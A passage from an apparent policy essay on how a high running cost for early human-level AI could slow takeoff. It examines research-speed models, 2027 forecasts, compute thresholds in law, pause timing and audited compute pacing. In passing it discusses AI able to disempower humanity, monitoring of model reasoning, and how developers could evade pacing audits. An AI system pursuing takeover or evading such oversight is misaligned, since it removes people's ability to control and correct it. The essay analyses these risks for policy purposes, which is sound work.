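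Tom Davidson's model gives another reason to doubt that an earlier takeoff would be softer. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), takeoff tends to be faster if AGI is easier to develop, because the largest training run would use only a small share of the world's chips when AI began to automate much of the economy, and developers could quickly raise that share. Davidson writes in a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that lowering his median estimate of the training compute needed for AGI from 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> operations would raise his probability of a takeoff in under a year from about 25% to about 40%.

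Davidson measures the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, while Shulman and Sandberg consider what happens after the first human-level system. Both could be right, in which case an early human-level AI might arrive abruptly and then multiply slowly.

### Able to do every task, but in small numbers

Davidson says AI could automate a task across the economy only when it is good enough at the task and there are enough copies to replace everyone who does it. An expensive system might be good enough long before there were enough copies.

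His central estimates leave a lot of room for this. He guessed that, with the algorithms of 2020, AGI would take 10<sup>36</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second to run. With some further assumptions, developers could run about 10 trillion copies by the time they trained it. With so much spare capacity, they could instead do a training run a hundredth the size and give the weaker model more time to think. In his example, they use enough compute to run 100 billion of the fully trained systems and get the output of 1 billion. Each unit of work takes a hundred times as much compute, but the developers reach full automation much sooner.

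Davidson thinks this trade could reduce the training needed by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and in his best-guess scenario it brings full automation forward by about five years. It also means there would be fewer human-level AIs at first, so the first AI workforce could be smaller than the human one.

He also considered the case where AGI is very easy to train. He warned that if training took less than about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, there might be too few copies to speed up research significantly. If each copy still needed the same compute to run, his ratio of training compute to running compute would give about 100,000 copies at that threshold. The $20,000-a-day system would start with far fewer.

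### Few for the economy, many for a laboratory

The main objection to expecting a slow takeoff is that even a few thousand copies of the AI could outnumber the researchers at a leading AI company, though they would be far too few to matter to the whole economy. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

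Like Gwern, Davidson suggests in his companion post that a laboratory might keep its best AI for research instead of selling it. He gives about a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy. A small economic effect would therefore be poor evidence that takeoff was going slowly.

But the number of copies is only one of the things that determine how fast research goes. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models a company that has fully automated its AI research. It replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. With Forethought's median values, a simple version of the model gives

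speed-up = n<sup>0.3</sup> × v<sup>0.5</sup> × c<sup>0.5</sup>

where n is the number of researchers compared with the original staff, v is how fast they think compared with a person, and c is the computing power for experiments compared with before. The exponents are below 1 because people and AIs working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, and because ideas are of limited use without experiments to test them.

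The table applies this formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers. The middle three rows all provide as much labour as 10,000 people.

| Researchers | Thinking speed | Compute for experiments | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 AIs, Forethought's case | 30 times human | Unchanged | 15 |
| 1,000 AIs | 10 times human | Unchanged | 3.2 |
| 10,000 AIs | Human | Unchanged | 2.0 |
| 100,000 AIs | One tenth of human | Unchanged | 1.3 |
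| 5,000 AIs and the original 1,000 people | Human | Halved | 1.2 |

Making researchers faster is worth more than adding more of them, so an expensive system that reaches human level by reasoning slowly loses much of its advantage. As the last row shows, the company also can't run 10,000 copies and keep its experiments going if the copies would use all of its chips. If it had been using those chips for experiments and now gives half of them to the copies, software progress becomes only about 1.2 times as fast, and no other division of the chips raises this above 1.3. Forethought's full model gives compute a smaller weight, which would raise the best result to about 1.4.

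Forethought assumes that a company has the same compute for experiments however many AIs it runs. In its scenario, 30,000 fast AIs do as much work as 900,000 people. If each human-equivalent cost $20,000 a day and each H100 cost $2 an hour, those AIs would need about 375 million H100s, more than 25 times as many as Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance research won't stall for lack of more chips until the late stages of such an explosion. But when copies of the AI are expensive to run, they compete with experiments for chips from the start.

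The calculation could still underestimate the effect of a small number of copies, because it assumes they are only as good as the staff they join. Forethought cites estimates from the AI 2027 scenario that an AI as good as the best programmers would make software progress about 5 times as fast, and that one better than the best researchers would make it 417 times as fast. Better judgement about which experiments to run could save much computing power. If a developer's extra spending on inference produced such judgement, a few thousand copies could have a far larger effect than the table suggests.

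### Whether research keeps accelerating

After the initial speed-up, progress in Forethought's model can accelerate or slow down, depending mainly on r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. A software doubling is any improvement equivalent to running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. At Forethought's median of 1.2, each takes about 3% less time than the one before. At 2.4 each takes 11% less, and at 0.6 each takes 15% more.

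The evidence for r is thin. Forethought began with research on computer vision, where efficiency doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. It raised this to 4, because new methods also make models more capable, then lowered it to 1.2, partly because its imaginary company gets no new chips and partly because improvements become harder to find. Several of these adjustments are guesses. Without the first adjustment, which doubled the estimate, r would end up below 1 and progress would slow down.

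How long acceleration can last depends on how far software is from its limits. Forethought estimates that software can still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, and calls this a massive uncertainty. It ran the model many times with values drawn from its ranges, including an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times. In about 60% of the runs, three years of progress at the recent pace happened within one year, and in about 20%, ten years of progress did.

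Holding compute fixed makes these results conservative, since a real company would keep buying chips. But the model also makes takeoff faster by assuming that nobody pauses to check that the AI is safe and that less capable systems haven't already found the easiest improvements. Forethought tested a version with gradual automation and got similar overall results, but it has little confidence in the exact numbers. For an expensive start, the most doubtful assumption is the initial speed-up of at least 2. If the speed-up were half as large, everything in the model would take twice as long.

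The copies could also work on making themselves cheaper. Software efficiency would have to double about 4.6 times to bring $20,000 a day down to the engineer's $800, if all the gains went into lower costs. Forethought assumes that it has recently doubled every three months. If AI sped this up eightfold, which is Forethought's median, the system would cost the same as the engineer after about 50 days. If the company began with a speed-up of 1.2 and kept half its chips for experiments, it would need about 11 months, even though it could run more copies as they became cheaper.

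### Whether building it sooner is safer

One argument for building human-level AI as soon as possible is that an early takeoff would be softer. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025), from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the reasoning. As long as the smartest AIs need nearly all of the world's computing hardware, no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of them thinking far faster than people, so humanity has time to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares think racing ahead would be suicidal anyway, because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems.

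*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, by Steven Byrnes, describes a related argument. Once the necessary algorithms exist, anyone with enough hardware could run them. The later they arrive, the more people will own that hardware and the harder it will be for governments to coordinate. Byrnes gives this argument little weight because he thinks the overhang already exists. If a gaming PC can run a human-level system, it's too late to keep the hardware scarce. By early 2023, Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 of the graphics cards he had in mind, mostly to individuals.

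This objection depends on Byrnes's low estimate of running costs. A system that costs $20,000 a day needs about 400 H100s per copy, and few people own that many, so the argument for building AI sooner is strongest in the expensive case. But Byrnes has also objected that the argument requires guessing which obstacles will be overcome first, in safety as well as in capability. For example, a better understanding of the brain could seem harmful because it shortens the final stage of AI development, or helpful because it starts that stage while there is less hardware. He sees no reliable way to choose between such stories.

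Trying to build AI sooner could also increase the supply of chips. Investors pay for data centres because they expect AI to keep improving, and faster progress gives them a reason to fund more. A developer that rushed to build human-level AI to avoid an overhang might therefore help create the hardware for one.

Suppose, though, that delaying human-level AI by a year would increase a developer's computing capacity fourfold and cut the compute each copy needs by two-thirds. The developer would begin with 120,000 copies instead of 10,000, but safety researchers would have an extra year to prepare. Whether the delay is better depends on how much they can learn from weaker models. If Bostrom is right that safety research will progress much faster once the real system exists, an earlier and smaller start has some appeal, provided the developer lets researchers use the system.

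People make the same argument against pausing AI development, since chips would accumulate during the pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people who argue this often don't say whether an overhang would make a pause harmful or only less helpful than it seems. The second claim is much easier to defend. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been without the limit.

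### Forecasts for 2027

If the shortest prominent forecasts are right, the world will soon find out how fast takeoff is. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By then, roughly, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

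The change was sudden. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened only slightly. At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the sudden change was METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, which the group used to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

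The group used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Adjust its main model to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

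The earliest date comes from the model that had just been wrong about the speed-up. When the model was also required to match the group's estimate for May, a smaller speed-up of 1.2, the forecast date moved later. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It acknowledges possible errors but doubts they would change the overall conclusion.

Others have moved in the same direction, but not always as far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking privately, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence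 explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The three simple extrapolations in the table don't include the price of running a copy, but a high price might not delay the superhuman researcher much. Replacing 1,000 human researchers with as many copies at $20,000 a day would cost about $1.8 billion a quarter, less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But the company would have no more researchers than before. Progress would become much faster only if the copies were far better than the people they replaced, or cheap enough for the company to run many more of them without giving up its experiments.

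## How law and policy could use or lengthen the period

If human-level AI arrives in 2027, governments will have to deal with it mostly under existing laws. The $20,000-a-day system would probably take between nine months and a little over two years to fall to the engineer's cost, and few legislatures can write a law and bring it into effect in that time.

### How long a law takes

The table shows how long three recent AI laws took. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which a legislature proposes the law on the day the system arrives, and the system's cost then falls tenfold a year.

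| Law | Proposed | Main duties for leading developers apply | Time taken | Daily cost of the system by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year | $2,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months | about $290 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | about $1 |

Only California would have acted while the system still cost more than the engineer. Even its figure understates the delay, because the state took almost two years counting from February 2024, when a state senator introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. The European figure slightly overstates the delay, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them later, largely in response to ChatGPT. They reached agreement in December 2023, but the duties didn't apply until August 2025,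 and the European Commission couldn't fine model developers until a year after that.

Governments can act much faster when they don't need a new law. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. But officials can use only the powers a legislature has already given them, and that order restricted who could use the model, not what Anthropic did with it internally.

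Voluntary agreements are also quick to make. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. By the end of September, six AI companies had signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical and summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord like this could be signed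 while human-level AI is still expensive, but a company that broke it would face little more than embarrassment.

### What the laws require of a model kept in-house

A developer that follows Gwern's advice and keeps its expensive system to itself would have few duties under the EU AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that plans to sell the model in Europe must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but most other duties begin only at launch. A developer can also avoid those duties by not launching in Europe. Ord noted that OpenAI's deep research, which relies on a lot of inference, was "conspicuously absent" in Europe.

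California's law covers more of what happens inside a company. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those internal risks, by default every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it releases that model to others.

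New York's final version closely follows California's but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

In California, officials could learn something about an expensive system during its first few months if its training had passed the threshold. They couldn't order the developer to stop using it or to give safety researchers access.

### Models that stay under the threshold

Legislators chose training compute as a trigger because it was easy to measure and roughly tracked how capable a model was. It can stop tracking capability when a developer gets its results from inference. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations performs like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. Its training compute is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one, though it performs like a model well above both.

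The example assumes that using 10,000 times more inference is worth about 1,000 times more training compute, or about 5.6 times for each tenfold increase in inference. That is near the middle of Epoch AI's range of three to ten. At the bottom of the range, the same model would perform like one trained with only about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and at the top like one trained with 10<sup>28</sup>. Gains from inference often level off before a 10,000-fold increase, so few models could improve this much on every task, but a company or a criminal group might need the improvement on only a few tasks.

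Better algorithms have already weakened the link too. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. It believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the change to bring more of its own models than of theirs under the rules.

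A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would still miss the model in Ord's example. Lowering it to 10<sup>24</sup> would cover that model but also many ordinary ones.

The same problem affects international agreements that depend on inspecting large data centres. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal that assumed governments could safely let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If a leading model needs less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, many more clusters are big enough.

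Training a system with 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. Training one with 10<sup>24</sup> takes about 290, fewer than the 400 or so that one copy of the $20,000-a-day system occupies while it works. Inspectors looking for an expensive system would have a better chance of finding the chips that run it than the chips that trained it. But Ord points out that developers can spread inference across ordinary data centres far more easily than training, which makes inference harder to track by watching the largest sites. He also expects checks on who rents chips, and limits on exporting them, to become less effective.

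Ord wants to keep thresholds because the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training, which benefit from extra inference too. He describes two ways to adjust the rules. A legislature could keep the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and add a lower one, such as 10<sup>24</sup>, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would catch his example, but regulators would have to decide which models qualify for the lower threshold. Alternatively, regulators could judge models by what they can do. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model on that basis, but SB 53 doesn't allow this.

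He also mentions proposals to regulate companies instead of individual models. Regulating companies would suit an expensive period better than either adjustment, because a company spending $200 million a day to run a secret system is easy to identify even if nobody knows how the system was trained.

### Testing at full strength and reporting what exists

Judging models by ability works only if evaluators give them enough compute. In AISI's hacking tests, the same models managed tasks of about 2 hours on a small inference budget and 14 hours on a large one. Ord wants regulators to assume large inference budgets when they assess a model's risks, and says the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already asks developers to take inference into account.

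A regulator could base the minimum budget for testing dangerous abilities on how much the developer lets its own system use. If a company lets its system use 50 million tokens on an important piece of research, evaluators should test dangerous abilities with at least 50 million. This could answer developers who object that no testing budget will satisfy everyone because somebody can always spend more. It also puts most of the cost on a company that has already decided such runs are worth paying for.

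Ord's other proposal is to require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term. This would do more than anything else in his report to make the period useful, because outside testing, a demonstration to politicians and Toner's preparations all depend on somebody knowing that the period has begun.

The usual objection to disclosure, that it helps competitors, is a fair concern when the disclosure is public, but a company can report to officials in confidence, as California's law already allows for assessments of internal risks. Companies have also become less protective of such information. McCandlish accepted that publishing training figures would have some downside for Anthropic but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret. OpenAI's chief scientist gave much the same reason for publishing his company's data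 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

### Hurrying to human-level AI, then waiting

All of these measures use whatever time a high price provides. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers how much time people should want. He recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

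Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and every day of delay costs around 170,000 lives to disease, ageing and other causes. He supposes that a superintelligent AI could cure ageing, so that people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, with a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching would increase life expectancy when

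(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever x is below about 97%.

Waiting is better than launching now if safety research reduces the risk fast enough. With the same figures, and counting a year of life as equally valuable whenever it comes, a person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. If the current risk from launching is p, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is falling each year by more than about

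0.025 × (1 − p) − 1/1,400

The first term is the cost of dying before the launch, and the small second term credits the extra time people live before it.

| Current risk from launching | Yearly fall in risk that justifies waiting | As a share of the current risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 percentage points | 46% |
| 20% | 1.9 percentage points | 10% |
| 50% | 1.2 percentage points | 2.4% |
| 80% | 0.4 percentage points | 0.5% |

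When the risk is already low, only very fast safety progress justifies waiting. Bostrom expects such progress just after the first human-level system exists, so in his fuller model the best policy is often to pause at that point for a few months to a few years. In many of his scenarios, the best policy also includes reaching that point sooner than developers otherwise would, so that the fast progress can begin.

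The best length depends on conditions during the pause. If AI just below human level makes the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, the pause should be shorter. If a medical breakthrough lets people live longer in the meantime, the pause can be longer. The length should also depend on test results. In one version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by a fifth. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

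Bostrom deliberately leaves out the future generations that human extinction would prevent from existing, and many people will reject that starting point. His own earlier work found that very long delays could be justified if future people count. Someone who gives weight to future people has even more reason to want a pause once the system exists, but should doubt the advice to hurry before then.

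That advice is also risky if nobody can enforce the pause. Bostrom thinks competition largely determines when human-level AI arrives, while company leaders or governments might have more control over what happens next. If he is wrong, rushing gives up time for research on weaker models and gains nothing. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

A high running cost would provide some of this pause without anyone having to enforce it. The cost of the $20,000 system might take about 17 months to fall to the engineer's wage, which would be long enough for the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects. But his pause is a delay in deployment, and a developer could use the system throughout it to build a stronger one.

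### Limits that every developer shares

Amodei disagrees with Bostrom about the first half of the plan. He wants to slow down before AI reaches critical levels of ability, partly because AI is already speeding up the development of its successors. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation should cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of leading AI development. The speed limits matter most while human-level AI is expensive, because they would apply to a system that its developer uses only to improve AI.

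Pachocki's common limits would give developers a shared point at which to stop training. He would base the limits on pretraining loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He says developers should reach safety milestones before passing a limit, and gives the example of a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

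There might be little time to reach an agreement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If Pachocki's window uses the same scale, a developer would need about seven weeks to cross it at the new rate, compared with about 11 months at the old one. An agreement that took a year to negotiate could easily come too late for its first limit to apply.

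Davidmanheim objects that the numbers aren't comparable between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Developers could fix this fairly easily by testing their models on the same text and dividing the loss by the number of characters.

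Inference is harder to deal with because a model's perplexity stays the same however long it reasons. A limit on perplexity could therefore miss an expensive human-level system for the same reason a training threshold does. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as a limit. Pachocki answers that the limits would also use other measurements. A test of what the system can do with a large inference budget would be an obvious choice.

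Perplexity may still be a better measure to limit than compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a comment that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on compute would miss these gains, while perplexity would reflect those that improve the main stage of training.

Other critics don't trust the people making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could benefit from rules that stop others from catching up. Amodei can reply that he is asking for laws and outside evaluators, so the companies wouldn't be the only judges of their own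 behaviour. This answers Karpf only if legislators write the rules themselves instead of adopting a draft from the market leader.

Agreement among companies is also hard to reach. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that the company will find it difficult to get every leading developer to accept one. Even willing companies may need government help, since Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* thought the effort would work only if it were international.

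### Moving compute from research to customers

A government could limit how much computing power a developer uses to improve a model, rather than limit what the model can do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a temporary ban on improving leading models, including those used only internally. A government could enforce this by requiring companies to use at least a certain share of their compute to serve customers.

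In November, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean described how outsiders could check compliance with such a rule. Their example compares a company before and after it slows down.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves AI's abilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else, including safety research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

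If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the company's capability research would run at about 55% of its former speed, so one of Gwern's three-to-six-month cycles would take about five and a half to eleven months. The company would also have more compute for earning money, which makes the rule easier to accept than a ban on using its chips.

Larsen and Dean propose four steps:

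1. The company records every job its chips run, including who started it, which model and data it used, and whether the results feed into training.
2. AI systems and people sort the jobs. Anything that improves AI's abilities counts as capability research, even if it also helps safety.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it didn't count as capability research.
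4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

The second step would cover an expensive system producing training data for its successor, because generating data counts as capability research. Work for customers also counts if the company later trains on the results. Otherwise a developer could sell a few copies at a nominal price and keep everything those copies produced.

The random sample gives a company a good reason not to mislabel much. It picks projects in proportion to the compute they use, so if a company has mislabelled a fraction f of that compute, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears among the 30 is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>30</sup>. That is 96% when f is 10%, and 45% when f is 2%. Over six months of fortnightly reports, a mislabelled project would almost certainly appear even when f is 2%, though someone reading its description would still have to recognise that it was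 mislabelled.

Larsen and Dean don't think these basic checks are strong enough to verify a slowdown when companies have so much to gain from cheating. They worry most that companies could do research on chips missing from their records, or do capability research under another name. Executives could lie about this, or staff could hide it from them. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to state explicitly that they aren't doing these things, in documents that carry penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety plans that SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures or new regulation as soon as possible. With further auditing measures, they believe the error could stay at around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, capability research would get 26% instead of 20% and run at 63% of its former speed instead of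 55%, so most of the slowdown would remain.

Growth in the supply of chips is a bigger problem. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, 20% of the total after ten months equals 66% of the total at the start. Research would still be slower than without the rule, but no slower than when the rule began. Regulators could lower the permitted share as the total grows, though they would have to argue with the companies over each reduction.

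The rule also depends on customers being able to use the extra compute. At $20,000 a day, few would want the human-level system, so the developer would probably fill most of those chips with older and cheaper models. That would help safety researchers, because the human-level system would stay scarce and work on making it cheaper would slow down. They would still need the developer to reserve some copies for them, which a rule about customers doesn't require.
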